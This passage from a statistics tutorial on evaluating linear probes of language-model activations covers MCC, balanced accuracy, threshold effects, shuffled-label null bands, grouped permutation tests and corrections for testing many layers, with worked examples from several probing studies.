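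The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the true and predicted labels, coded as 0 and 1:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average. If a probe always gives the same answer, the formula becomes 0/0. Chicco and Jurman replace the zero counts with a very small number, let it shrink toward zero, and obtain 0 as the natural value. The example probe gets 0.38.

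Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 whenever the threshold is fixed. They call it the only score that is high only when a classifier gets most positives and most negatives right. That is too strong, since balanced accuracy above 0.75 also requires both recalls to exceed 0.5. What MCC adds is a requirement about the predictions. Its square equals

(R₊ + R₋ − 1) · (precision + NPV − 1)

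where NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of "negative" predictions that are correct. Precision falls as positives become rarer, and MCC falls with it. With the example probe's recalls, it would be 0.45 on balanced data and 0.14 at 1% positive.

MCC is therefore a poor way to compare signals across datasets with different prevalence. The Qwen probe with 96.91% balanced accuracy has an MCC of only 0.11, because nearly all its flags are false. MCC can also be too high when a probe flags very few examples. The probe that got its only flag right by luck has an MCC of 0.27, although its balanced accuracy is only 54%.

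The table gives the values for the running example. The "Coin toss" column gives the average values when each prompt is labeled positive with probability one half.

| Score | Always "negative" | Always "positive" | Coin toss | Example probe | Changes with prevalence | Changes with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | No | Yes |
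| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | No | No |
| Precision | Undefined | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| F1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.46 | Yes | Yes |
| MCC | 0 by convention | 0 by convention | 0 | 0.38 | Yes | Yes |

These are the levels for answers that ignore the activations. A probe fitted to shuffled labels can land above or below them.

In cross-validation, averaging the five balanced accuracies gives the same result as pooling all 500 predictions into one confusion matrix when every fold has the same class counts. The two methods can give different values for precision, F1 and MCC, and precision may be undefined in a fold where the probe flags nothing, so pooling is safer for these metrics. Averaging is safer for AUROC, because each fold has its own fitted probe and an output of 1.3 from one probe may not be equivalent to 1.3 from another.

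### One probe at three thresholds

All the scores except AUROC depend on both how well the probe ranks the prompts and where the researcher puts the cutoff. The next table shows the example probe at three cutoffs, with the case worked out above in the middle column.

| | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found, of 12 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| False alarms, of 88 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
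| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Accuracy is highest with the high threshold, and balanced accuracy is highest with the low one. The probe's weights are the same in all three columns. In a layer sweep, accuracy could differ this much between two neighbouring layers only because the fitted constant b changed.

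The best cutoffs for accuracy and balanced accuracy differ for a simple reason. Suppose the probe gives a prompt a probability p of being positive, and that these probabilities match the real frequencies. Flagging the prompt raises the expected accuracy if p is above 0.5. For balanced accuracy, flagging adds p/n₊ to the expected recall of positives and takes (1 − p)/n₋ from that of negatives. The gain is larger when

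p / (1 − p) > n₊ / n₋

which is the same as p > π. In the running example, the best cutoff for balanced accuracy is therefore 0.12. Judging an unweighted probe by balanced accuracy at the default cutoff of 0.5 combines a threshold meant for one score with a different score. Class weighting moves the threshold to roughly the right place for balanced accuracy, and so does setting it on the inner folds.

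Threshold effects can be large, as in Mendi and Bent's fine-tuning experiment. When half of the training examples called for speaking up, a much higher share than in the test data, macro-F1 fell from 0.536 to 0.357. AUROC was 0.637 before and 0.66 after, although the 95% interval for the second figure, 0.58 to 0.74, is too wide to exclude a modest loss.

### When the majority-class rate is the right comparison

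Accuracy minus the majority-class rate shows whether using the probe would lead to fewer mistakes than ignoring it, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and positives are as common in use as in the test data. With its middle threshold, the example probe would cause two more mistakes per 100 prompts than never raising an alarm, so nobody should use it under those conditions.

Mistakes are rarely equally bad, and the identity extends easily to unequal costs. If a missed positive costs M and a false alarm costs A, the saving per prompt compared with never raising an alarm is

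(M · TP − A · FP) / n

With 6 true positives and 8 false alarms, the probe is worth using if a miss is more than 1.33 times as harmful as a false alarm. When a monitor is meant to detect rare but serious behaviour, a miss may be hundreds of times as harmful, so a probe can be well worth using even if its accuracy is below the majority-class rate.

Comparing accuracy with the majority-class rate is also a demanding test for a signal. If a probe for a minority class has more true positives than false alarms, the inequality for the rates implies that R₊ is greater than F, so its balanced accuracy on the same prompts must be above 0.5. But a probe can have balanced accuracy above 0.5 without having more true positives than false alarms. Accuracy above the majority-class rate is therefore evidence of a signal, subject to the usual doubt about chance, while accuracy below it does not rule one out.

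The choice of score matters much less when the classes are nearly balanced, because the majority-class rate is then close to 0.5 and accuracy nearly equals balanced accuracy. Researchers can balance the classes by discarding examples of the larger one. To compare how well different models' activations predict correct answers, Kazei draws 30 random subsamples with equal numbers from each class and refits the probes on each. A probe that always gives the same answer then scores 0.5 for every model, whatever the model's original error rate. In the running example, each subsample would keep 60 positives and 60 negatives and leave out 380 prompts. The negatives would vary between subsamples, but the same 60 positives would appear in all of them.

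### Refusals and wrong answers in three small models

Kazei's probe for telling refusals from wrong answers shows what a full report looks like. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the questions in the benchmark and answered 402 wrongly, so always predicting "wrong" has an accuracy of 0.732. The probe at the last layer, layer 28, reached 0.894, with these counts:

| | Predicted refusal | Predicted wrong answer |
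|---|---|---|
| 147 refusals | 122 | 25 |
| 402 wrong answers | 33 | 369 |

The identity gives a margin of (122 − 33)/549 = 0.162, or 16.2 points. Recall is 0.830 for refusals and 0.918 for wrong answers, balanced accuracy is 0.874, and AUROC is 0.944. The counts also give a precision of 0.79 and an MCC of 0.74. Every score is well above what a constant answer would score, so the probe does more than predict the common class.

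If only 12% of the examples were refusals, as in the running example, the same recalls would raise accuracy to 0.907, but the majority-class rate would be 0.88, so the margin would shrink to 2.7 points. Below about 9% refusals, the same probe with the same threshold would be less accurate than always predicting the majority class, even though its balanced accuracy would still be 0.874.

Changing which questions are included has a similar effect. All 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training data ends. When Kazei kept only questions about such events, 393 examples remained and the probe's accuracy fell from 0.894 to 0.870. Its margin over the majority-class rate grew from 16.2 to 24.4 points, because removing 156 wrong answers lowered that rate to 0.626. A plot of accuracy alone would make the probe on the smaller set look slightly worse. Kazei avoids this by drawing a separate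 majority-class line for each label on the layer plots.

Kazei ran the same comparison on two other models. The last column below shows the share of the constant answer's mistakes that the probe removes, calculated by dividing the margin by the constant answer's error rate.

| Model | Accuracy at the best layer | Majority-class rate | Margin | Share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 91.9% | 3.9 points | 48% |
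| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 73.2% | 16.2 points | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 53.6% | 30.3 points | 65% |

Ranking the models by accuracy gives the opposite order from ranking them by margin. Llama's 95.8% accuracy is the highest but the least impressive, because Llama refused almost every question about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Always predicting "refusal" would be right 91.9% of the time. That constant prediction would also have an F1 of 0.96 if refusals were the positive class, as they were for Qwen.

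The margins aren't fully comparable either. A probe can beat the constant answer by at most the constant answer's error rate, which is 8.1 points for Llama and 46.4 for Gemma. Dividing each margin by its model's maximum gives the share of the constant answer's mistakes that the probe removes, and on this measure the three models look much closer.

Even so, Llama's accuracy doesn't show how well the probe recognises the rare class, which for this model is wrong answers. Kazei's percentages imply about 44 wrong answers and 500 refusals, so a margin of 3.9 points means the probe classifies about 21 more responses correctly than always predicting refusal would. The probe may have found 21 of the wrong answers with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74, or all 44 with 23 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Both cases give the same raw accuracy, so the confusion matrix is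 needed to distinguish them.

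## How refitting on shuffled labels gives a null band

A constant answer has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, but a fitted probe usually scores above or below that, even when the activations contain no information about the label. With only 12 positives in the held-out data, such a probe can easily score 0.42 or 0.56. To judge the example probe's 0.70, the researcher needs to know how far from 0.5 the same procedure can score by chance. The most direct way to find out is to shuffle the labels and rerun the procedure many times.

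Refitting on shuffled labels is older than language models. Golland and Fischl used it for classifiers that separate two groups of medical scans. Both that task and probing are difficult because there are few examples and each one is a very long list of numbers.

### Shuffle, refit, score, repeat

The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable given the activations. If 60 of the 500 prompts are positive, this means that all of the about 10⁷⁸ ways to choose those 60 were equally likely, whatever activations the model produced. Under this hypothesis, the real labels are one random draw from these possibilities, and each shuffle gives another.

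For the running example, the procedure is:

1. Run the whole layer sweep on the real labels and record the score at each depth.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts and leave the activations where they are. Shuffle within each outer fold, so that every fold still has 12 positives and 88 negatives.
3. Repeat every step that uses labels: drawing the stratified inner folds, choosing C, fitting the final probe, and setting a threshold if there is one. Use the same shuffled labels at all 33 depths.
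4. Score the refitted probes exactly as in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are m shuffles, for example 200.

The researcher doesn't need to repeat steps that don't use the labels. The activations stay the same for every shuffle, and so do the means, standard deviations and principal components of each outer training part. The rotation into 399 dimensions also depends only on the activations, so the researcher can compute it once per outer fold and reuse it. This saves most of the computation in the fits on the full training parts.

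The researcher should repeat, for each shuffle, every choice made by looking at scores, including the choice of C. Choosing C once on the real labels and reusing it for all the shuffles would save more computation, but it would favour the real labels, because the penalty was chosen to suit them. Picking the best of five penalties can raise a score by luck, and the shuffled scores must include the same luck for the comparison to be fair. The same applies if the researcher tried two token positions or three versions of the preprocessing and kept the best curve.

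For a single split, the researcher can run a test that takes much less compute than refitting, by keeping the probe fitted on the real labels and shuffling only the 100 held-out labels. The example probe flagged 14 prompts, of which 6 were positive. If the 12 positive labels fell on the held-out prompts at random, 6 or more would land among those 14 about once in 700 shuffles. This is Fisher's exact test, which needs no simulation. It is a valid test of whether this one probe's predictions are associated with the labels. It is not valid for five-fold cross-validation, because the prompts that score one probe also help train the other four, so the five fold scores are not independent.

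Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe the label shuffle as a test of whether the classifier has found real class structure in the data. They pair it with a test of whether the classifier exploits dependencies between features. This second test keeps the labels fixed and shuffles each feature's values separately among examples of the same class, which preserves each feature's average in each class but removes the correlations between features within each class.

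The feature shuffle is less useful for a layer sweep, because only the label shuffle bears on whether a layer contains the label. Many of the 4,096 numbers in an activation vary together, so their errors do too. The feature shuffle breaks those correlations and turns the numbers into thousands of separate weak clues whose errors cancel, so a probe may well score higher on the shuffled data than on the real data.

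Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the labels and activations are related in some way. To test whether training put that information in the activations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the network with a copy whose weights have been randomised.

### From shuffled scores to a band and a p-value

Each depth now has one real score and 200 shuffled ones. The range from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest shuffled score is a 95% null band. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the real score is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. It lands above the band with probability 5/201 and below it with the same probability, so it falls outside the band about 5% of the time.

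The p-value expresses the same comparison as one number. Let b be the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Most people's first guess would be b/m, the share of shuffles that did as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why that is too small. Let u be the true probability that a random shuffle matches or beats the real score. If the null hypothesis holds, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given u, b follows a binomial distribution, so averaging over u gives

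P(b) = ∫₀¹ B(m, b) · uᵇ · (1 − u)^(m−b) du = 1/(m + 1)

where B(m, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things out of m. All m + 1 possible values of b are equally likely, and the chance of getting b or fewer is (b + 1)/(m + 1). The ranking argument gives the same answer without the integral, because the real labels are one of m + 1 labelings that the null hypothesis treats alike.

The difference matters most with few shuffles. A researcher who runs 20 shuffles and declares success whenever b/m is at most 0.05 accepts both b = 0 and b = 1. When there is no signal, the false alarm rate is therefore 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of the intended 5%. With 200 shuffles, the rate is 11/201, or 5.5%.

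A worse problem is that b/m can equal zero. Phipson and Smyth wrote for geneticists, who may test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a more extreme test statistic on the real data than on any shuffle, and so get a p-value of zero. The usual corrections for multiple tests multiply each p-value by some factor, so they can't change a p-value of zero.

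Adding one to both the count and the number of shuffles, m, makes the smallest possible p-value 1/(m + 1). This is about 0.0099 for 100 shuffles and just under 0.005 for 200. A reported p of 0.005 from 200 shuffles therefore means only that no shuffle matched or exceeded the accuracy on the real labels. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles.

Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) summarises an objection by Pesarin and Salmaso to the added one. They object that the formula treats the real score as one more draw from the null distribution, which it is only if the null hypothesis is true. Brainder still prefers the formula for practical work. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate u, but a p-value is meant to limit false alarms, which occur only when the null hypothesis is true.

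The formula slightly overstates the p-value when the shuffles are drawn independently, as they nearly always are in practice, because a draw may repeat an earlier one or reproduce the real labels. Phipson and Smyth calculate that with 1,000 possible distinct results, the overstatement is about 2% for a p-value of 0.05. It is negligible with 10⁷⁸ possible labelings, but it can matter when the labels belong to a handful of groups.

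More shuffles also make the result vary less. If the true u is 0.05, the share of 200 shuffles that match the real score has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points from run to run, so a p of 0.04 could easily have been 0.06 with another random seed. The test is valid either way, but a researcher whose p is that close to a cutoff should run a few thousand shuffles and choose the number before running them.

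### A single shuffled run is not a band

Researchers often fit a probe to random labels once, or average a few such runs, and report that the result was near 0.5. This is useful for catching bugs such as test labels leaking into training, which may let a probe score well even on random labels. But one run doesn't show how much such scores vary.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) includes a check of this kind. Hong and Quan trained probes at every layer of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to tell whether the model had received a real image or a black one. For three of the models, they also fitted probes to random labels on 1,000 samples. The balanced accuracy of these random-label probes averaged 0.478 to 0.486 over the layers and did not exceed 0.530 at any layer, while the probes for black images reached at least 0.99.

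With a gap that large, a band would add nothing, but the check would be of little help for a real score of 0.55. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a random labelling that happens to suit one layer tends to suit the next. The range of scores over 28 to 40 layers therefore can't replace a band from separate shuffles. An average slightly below 0.5 is also unremarkable, because a single random labelling of 1,000 examples gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the layers can all deviate together.

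Averaging several runs has a different drawback, because it estimates the centre of the null distribution but hides its width. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, shows how much the width can vary. Zare fitted linear probes to the outputs of BIOT and REVE, two neural networks pretrained on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), and refitted each probe on 100 shuffles of the labels.

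| Task and network | Real AUROC | Mean of shuffles | Standard deviation of shuffles | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 | 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 | 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 | 0.090 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 | 0.106 | 0.0990 |

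The standard deviations differ by a factor of eleven, which the averages don't show because all five are close to 0.5. In the last row, 9 of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high as the real AUROC of 0.670, even though the shuffled average was only 0.517. If the shuffled scores had varied as little as in the first row, 0.670 would have been overwhelming evidence that the probe beats chance.

Five shuffled-label runs are too few to settle such a case, because even if the real score beats all five, the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reporting the standard error of their average also makes the null band look too narrow, since it measures uncertainty in the average and is less than half the standard deviation of a single run.

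A textbook formula can't replace refitting either. The Alzheimer's comparison has 36 patients and 29 healthy people. If their scores were in random order, AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. In Zare's refits for REVE, with one averaged vector per person, the standard deviation was 0.114, probably because the cross-validated probes share most of their training data. When a shuffled labelling lines up by chance with a broad pattern in the data, all five probes learn the pattern and score higher on their test folds. The scores then move up or down together, so their average varies more than it would if the folds were independent.

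### Where the accuracy band sits

Shuffled scores do not always gather around 0.5. For raw accuracy, their location depends on how often the shuffled probes flag a prompt.

Suppose a probe flags a share q of the prompts at random. It gets a positive prompt right with probability q and a negative one with probability 1 − q. With π again the share of positives,

expected accuracy = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

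For the running example, this equals 0.88 − 0.76q. Chance accuracy is therefore 0.88 for a probe that flags nothing, 0.79 for one that flags 12% of prompts (the true share), and 0.50 for one that flags half of them.

For the same activations and labels, the fitting choices determine q, the fraction of prompts the probe flags. An unweighted probe with a very strong penalty flags nothing, so every shuffle has an accuracy of exactly 0.88 and the band shrinks to a line. With balanced class weights and the same penalty, the probe's outputs stay near zero, it flags about half of the prompts, and the band moves down to around 0.50.

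As a result, a probe's accuracy can be above the null band but below the majority-class rate. Suppose the shuffled probes flag 14 of the 100 held-out prompts, as the example probe does. Their accuracies centre on 0.77, and about 99% of them fall between 0.74 and 0.82. The example probe's 0.86 is far above that range, so its predictions are related to the labels. It still makes two more mistakes than a probe that always predicts "negative".

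The accuracy band can also hide a probe's signal. An unweighted probe tends to be less confident when there is nothing to learn, so the shuffled probes might flag only 2 prompts each. Usually both flags are wrong, which gives an accuracy of 0.86. If one is correct by chance, the accuracy is 0.88, and if both are, it is 0.90. Every shuffled probe then matches or beats the example probe's accuracy, so b = 200 and p = 1, although the example probe found half of the positives and the shuffled probes found hardly any.

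Both p-values are valid, because the false alarm rate is correct for any score as long as the researcher treats real and shuffled labels alike. But when positives are rare, a probe that never predicts the positive class still gets high raw accuracy, and probes trained on shuffled labels often behave this way.

Balanced accuracy removes most of this problem, because its chance level is 0.5 for every q. When the shuffled probes flag 2 prompts, their balanced accuracy is 0.49, 0.54 or 0.58, depending on how many of the two are positive, and the example probe's 0.70 is higher than all three. When they flag 14 at random, about one shuffle in 700 reaches 0.70.

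This test can still miss a real difference when the real probe flags nothing. In the earlier example, where two groups of prompts have risks of 20% and 4%, the real probe ties with every shuffled probe that also flags nothing, and ties count toward b. AUROC would detect the difference between the groups, so it is the safer score for this test.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes to read the running count of open brackets in program code, where high counts are rare, and reported both accuracy and balanced accuracy because they differed by as much as 0.55. A plot of raw accuracy needs both the null band and the majority-class line, because a curve can be above either one and below the other.

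### Why shuffled scores can fall below one half

A balanced accuracy or AUROC below 0.5 is often due to random variation rather than a bug, even though it suggests that the probe would do better with its answers reversed. In Zare's Alzheimer's comparison with REVE, where the standard deviation was 0.114, a shuffled score of 0.39 is no more unusual than one of 0.62.

The average over many shuffles should still be 0.5 if the researcher scores each fold separately. Once the folds are fixed, the shuffled training labels determine how many held-out prompts are positive but not which ones, so they can't help a probe rank the prompts within a fold.

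Pooling predictions from different folds changes this, because the number of positives left for training now matters. The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single prompt. A probe that learns only the base rate gives a probability of 59/499 when the held-out prompt is positive, because 59 of the 499 training prompts are positive, and 60/499 when it is negative. Every positive prompt therefore scores lower than every negative one, and the pooled AUROC is exactly 0. Similarly, on balanced data, a probe that predicts the more common training label would be wrong every time.

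Using five folds weakens the effect but may not remove it. If the researcher shuffles labels across all 500 prompts and keeps the old folds, one fold may have 8 positives and another 16. The probe tested on the fold with 16 is trained on the fewest positives, so it gives the lowest probabilities to the fold that should get the highest. Shuffling within folds, as in step 2 above, prevents this by keeping the class counts equal across folds.

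A probe trained on real labels can score far below 0.5 when examples come in opposite pairs. Hong and Quan's curve for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision starts at 0.19 and reaches 1.00 by layer 4. Chance for balanced accuracy is 0.5, although they describe the 0.19 as chance.

The design of the data may explain this. Each question appears twice, once with its real image and once with a black one. Llama's text layers receive image information only through special cross-attention layers, so before the first of these, the last-token vectors of the two versions would be identical. If the folds did not keep the two versions together, then about four times in five, the other version of a held-out example was in the training data with the opposite label. A probe that had memorised its training data would repeat that label and be wrong. When both versions were in the test fold, it would predict the same label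 for both and get one right. Perfect memorisation would therefore give an accuracy of about 0.10, and partial memorisation would give one between 0.10 and 0.5.

If this explanation is right, 0.19 is a chance level, but only for this arrangement of pairs and folds. Randomly swapping the two labels within each pair would reproduce it, and the real score would fall inside the resulting band. If the shuffle ignored the pairs, the band would centre on 0.5 and the first layer would look worse than chance for no apparent reason.

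### Prompts that belong together

The paired images violate exchangeability, which requires that any prompt could have had any other prompt's label. Paraphrases of one request, prompts built from one template, and tokens of one prompt also violate it, because they share a label or constrain each other's labels.

Suppose the 500 prompts were five paraphrases of each of 100 requests, and 12 of the requests were positive. The class counts are still 60 and 440, but the 60 positive prompts come from only 12 requests. The researcher has to decide whether to keep each request's paraphrases together when splitting the data, and again when shuffling the labels.

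| | Shuffle single prompts | Shuffle whole requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Split single prompts** | The real probe recognises requests from training, while the shuffled ones gain little from this. False alarms are very likely. | Real and shuffled probes both recognise requests. False alarms are under control, but a real signal may not stand out. |
| **Split whole requests** | The real score reflects new requests, but the band is too narrow. False alarms are likely. | The real score reflects new requests, and the band has the right width. |

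The top left cell is the default in most software and the most likely to mislead. Even if the 100 requests had been labelled by coin toss, a probe could learn which requests were positive and recognise their paraphrases in the test fold. It would score far above 0.5 and higher than all 200 shuffled probes. When labels are shuffled across single prompts, paraphrases of the same request no longer reliably share a label, so the shuffled probes can't raise their scores by recognising paraphrases.

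Splitting by request corrects the real score but not the null band. Within a test fold, the probe tends to score five paraphrases of a request alike, so it tends to get all five right or all five wrong. Shuffling labels prompt by prompt treats the five as independent, so chance variation averages out too much and the band is too narrow.

Zare's dementia data has this structure on a large scale. The comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people uses 13,170 four-second stretches of EEG from 65 people, each with one diagnosis. For the BIOT probes, Zare therefore shuffled the diagnoses among people, gave each person's new diagnosis to all of that person's stretches, and kept each person within one fold. The shuffled AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.073. Shuffling the stretches individually would have given roughly 0.005, by the formula for scores in random order. An AUROC of 0.55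 is within one standard deviation of chance under the person-level shuffle, but would have been about ten standard deviations above chance if the stretches had been shuffled individually.

A probe fitted to every token of a prompt has the same problem. If the prompts in the running example average 200 tokens, the probe has 100,000 examples but still only 60 positive prompts. The shuffle has to reassign labels by prompt, so that all tokens in a prompt get the same new label.

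When the label varies within groups, the researcher should shuffle labels inside each group, not shuffle whole groups. In Zare's seizure data, each of the 23 patients has both seizure and non-seizure recordings, in a ratio of one to three. Zare shuffled labels within each patient, which preserves that ratio. Similarly, if a prompt template has harmful and harmless versions, the researcher should shuffle labels only among versions of that template.

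The within-patient shuffle may still make the null band a little too narrow. A seizure usually lasts longer than four seconds, so seizure recordings come in runs of similar recordings, and shuffling the labels one by one breaks up those runs. The true spread could be larger than 0.010, but with a real AUROC of 0.793, it would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion.

A researcher can also restrict the shuffle to rule out a known explanation. In Kazei's Qwen3-1.7B data, all of the refusals and 246 of the 402 wrong answers concerned events after the model's training data ends. An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between refusals and recent events, so a probe that only detects recent events would score above the null band. If the researcher instead shuffles labels only among the questions on recent events and leaves the others as wrong answers, every shuffle preserves the link.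 A probe that detects recent events perfectly, and nothing else, has an AUROC of 0.69, so the shuffled scores would centre somewhere near 0.69 instead of 0.5. This is a harder and more informative standard for Kazei's 0.944.

With few groups, the number of possible shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. If 2 of 10 groups are positive, there are 45 ways to choose them, so p cannot fall below 1/45, or 0.022, however many random shuffles are run. It is better to go through all 45. With one positive group among 10, the minimum is 0.1, so no result can reach the usual 0.05. Bonás and colleagues' data have only one positive group, because both unsafe responses come from one family of scenarios. A split that keeps the family together puts both positives on the same side, so no probe can train on one and be tested on the other.

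### Two hundred shuffles per layer on Llama-3.3-70B

Jalal-Kamali's sweep, described earlier, applies most of this method to predicting whether Llama-3.3-70B will respond to a prompt with a clarifying question, as it did for 42 of the 100 prompts. At each of the 20 depths, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times and reran the entire procedure after each shuffle, including the choice of penalty, for a total of 4,000 reruns. The p-values use Phipson and Smyth's formula.

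Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, peaking at 0.866. Every layer from 4 onward beat its shuffled scores, and from layer 16 onward the real score was higher than all 200, which gives the smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles, about 0.005.

The choice of score matters little here because always guessing the more common answer would be right only 58% of the time. The shuffled labels matter more because a probe with 8,192 weights can fit any labelling of 100 prompts. Judging by the shuffled-label results, this capacity can't explain held-out scores above 0.8.

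Jalal-Kamali's claim starts at layer 4, which implies that the balanced accuracy of 0.63 at layer 0 did not beat the shuffled scores. Cross-validated predictions aren't independent, and with 100 prompts the shuffled scores can evidently spread wider than they would if the predictions were independent coin tosses. Independent coin tosses would give balanced accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.05, so 0.63 would be 2.6 standard deviations above 0.5, for a p-value of about 0.005. A reader who saw only the curve and a line at 0.5 would probably have concluded that the first layer already contained the label.

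The p-values cannot rank the layers that beat all 200 shuffles. Layer 20, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, and the peak, at 0.866, both have the minimum p-value. More shuffles might separate them, but a smaller p-value would only be stronger evidence against chance. Balanced accuracy is a better guide to how readable the label is. Each p-value also applies to a single layer and does not account for the sweep having tried 20.

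## Reading a whole curve: many layers, one chance of error

A pointwise band, which is a null band computed for one layer alone, limits the chance of a false alarm at that layer only. A sweep gives chance 33 opportunities. Suppose the activations in the running example contain nothing about the label at any depth, and the researcher marks every depth whose real score is above the 95th percentile of its own shuffled scores. If the depths were independent, the chance of marking at least one would be

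1 − 0.95³³ = 0.82

The upper edge of a two-sided 95% band is stricter, since only 2.5% of shuffled scores lie above it, but the chance would still be 57%.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so they are not independent, and this lowers the chance of a false crossing somewhere in the sweep. The chance would be 40% if the 33 depths behaved like ten independent ones, and 23% if they behaved like five. The true figure depends on the model, the prompts and the probe, so nobody knows it in advance.

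Correlation between layers bunches false crossings together without changing their average number, which is 33 × 0.05, or 1.65 per sweep. Most sweeps over uninformative activations then have no false crossings, and a few have a long run of them. Six neighbouring layers can therefore all be above their pointwise limits because of a single chance error.

### An uncorrected map of a random network

The best-known warning about this comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

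*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. The paper takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and computes the principal components at every layer. It then maps the components by layer and colours each cell where the component's correlation with the review's sentiment has a p-value below 0.05. Some cells are coloured even though the network is untrained.

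With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to colour a cell, though it accounts for only about 1% of the variance. In a map of 13 depths and 20 components, about 13 of the 260 cells would be coloured by chance. According to the paper, the coloured cells would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons, which it deliberately omits.

In the same figure, a linear probe on the random activations has accuracy above chance. Correcting for the number of layers may not remove that result, because random layers still pass on some information about which words a sentence contains.

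### One threshold for the whole sweep

The maximum-over-layers threshold solves the problem by treating the sweep as one test. It uses the same shuffled-label refits as the pointwise band:

1. Arrange the shuffled scores in a table with 200 rows, one per shuffle, and 33 columns, one per depth. Each row must come from one set of shuffled labels, used at every depth.
2. Keep only the highest score in each row.
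3. Sort the 200 highest scores. The threshold is the tenth from the top.
4. Compare the real score at every depth with this one threshold. Any depth above it passes.

If no layer contains information about the label, the ranking argument for a single layer also applies to the highest score across layers. The highest score with the real labels therefore beats the threshold with probability 10/201, just under 5%. If any layer's score beats the threshold, the highest score does too, so the chance of at least one false crossing anywhere on the curve is the same, however strongly the layers are correlated.

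For this to work, the researcher must apply the same shuffle to every layer. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations in place, so neighbouring layers are as similar in the shuffled sweeps as in the real one. If the researcher drew a new shuffle for each layer, the highest scores would behave as if the layers were independent, and the threshold would usually be too high.

A layer's adjusted p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b now counts the shuffles whose highest score across all layers is at least as high as that layer's real score. The smallest possible value is still 1/201.

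Correcting for the number of layers often raises the significance threshold only slightly. Suppose the five-fold AUROC from shuffled labels has a standard deviation of 0.04 at every layer, roughly what randomly ordered scores would give with 12 positives and 88 negatives per fold. The pointwise limit is then about 0.57. The maximum-over-layers threshold is about 0.60 if the layers behave like ten independent ones, and 0.62 if all 33 are independent. A layer at 0.75 would still be significant after either correction, while a layer at 0.58 would pass only the pointwise limit.

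The correction matters more for the example probe's balanced accuracy of 0.70 on a single fold of 100 prompts. About one shuffle in 700 reaches that score at a given layer. If the probe is the best of 33 independent ones, the chance that at least one of them reaches 0.70 with shuffled labels is about 4.7%, or one in 21.

The threshold works best when shuffled scores are spread about equally at every layer, which is often not the case for raw accuracy. At one layer the shuffled probes may flag nothing and always score 0.88, while at another they flag 14 prompts and score around 0.77. The first layer would set the threshold for both, so a real accuracy of 0.86 at the second could not pass, even though it is far above that layer's shuffled scores. AUROC avoids most of this problem. The researcher can also subtract each layer's mean and divide by its standard deviation before taking the highest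 value in each row. The mean and standard deviation should come from all 201 rows, including the real one, so that the real sweep is treated the same way as the shuffled ones.

### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of 33 layers needs a p-value of at most 0.05/33, or 0.0015. This keeps the chance of any false crossing below 5%, however the layers are correlated. The correction is barely stricter than the maximum-over-layers threshold when layers are independent, but it can be much stricter than necessary when they are correlated.

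It also needs far more shuffles. The smallest p-value from m shuffles is 1/(m + 1), so

1/(m + 1) ≤ 0.05/33, which gives m ≥ 659

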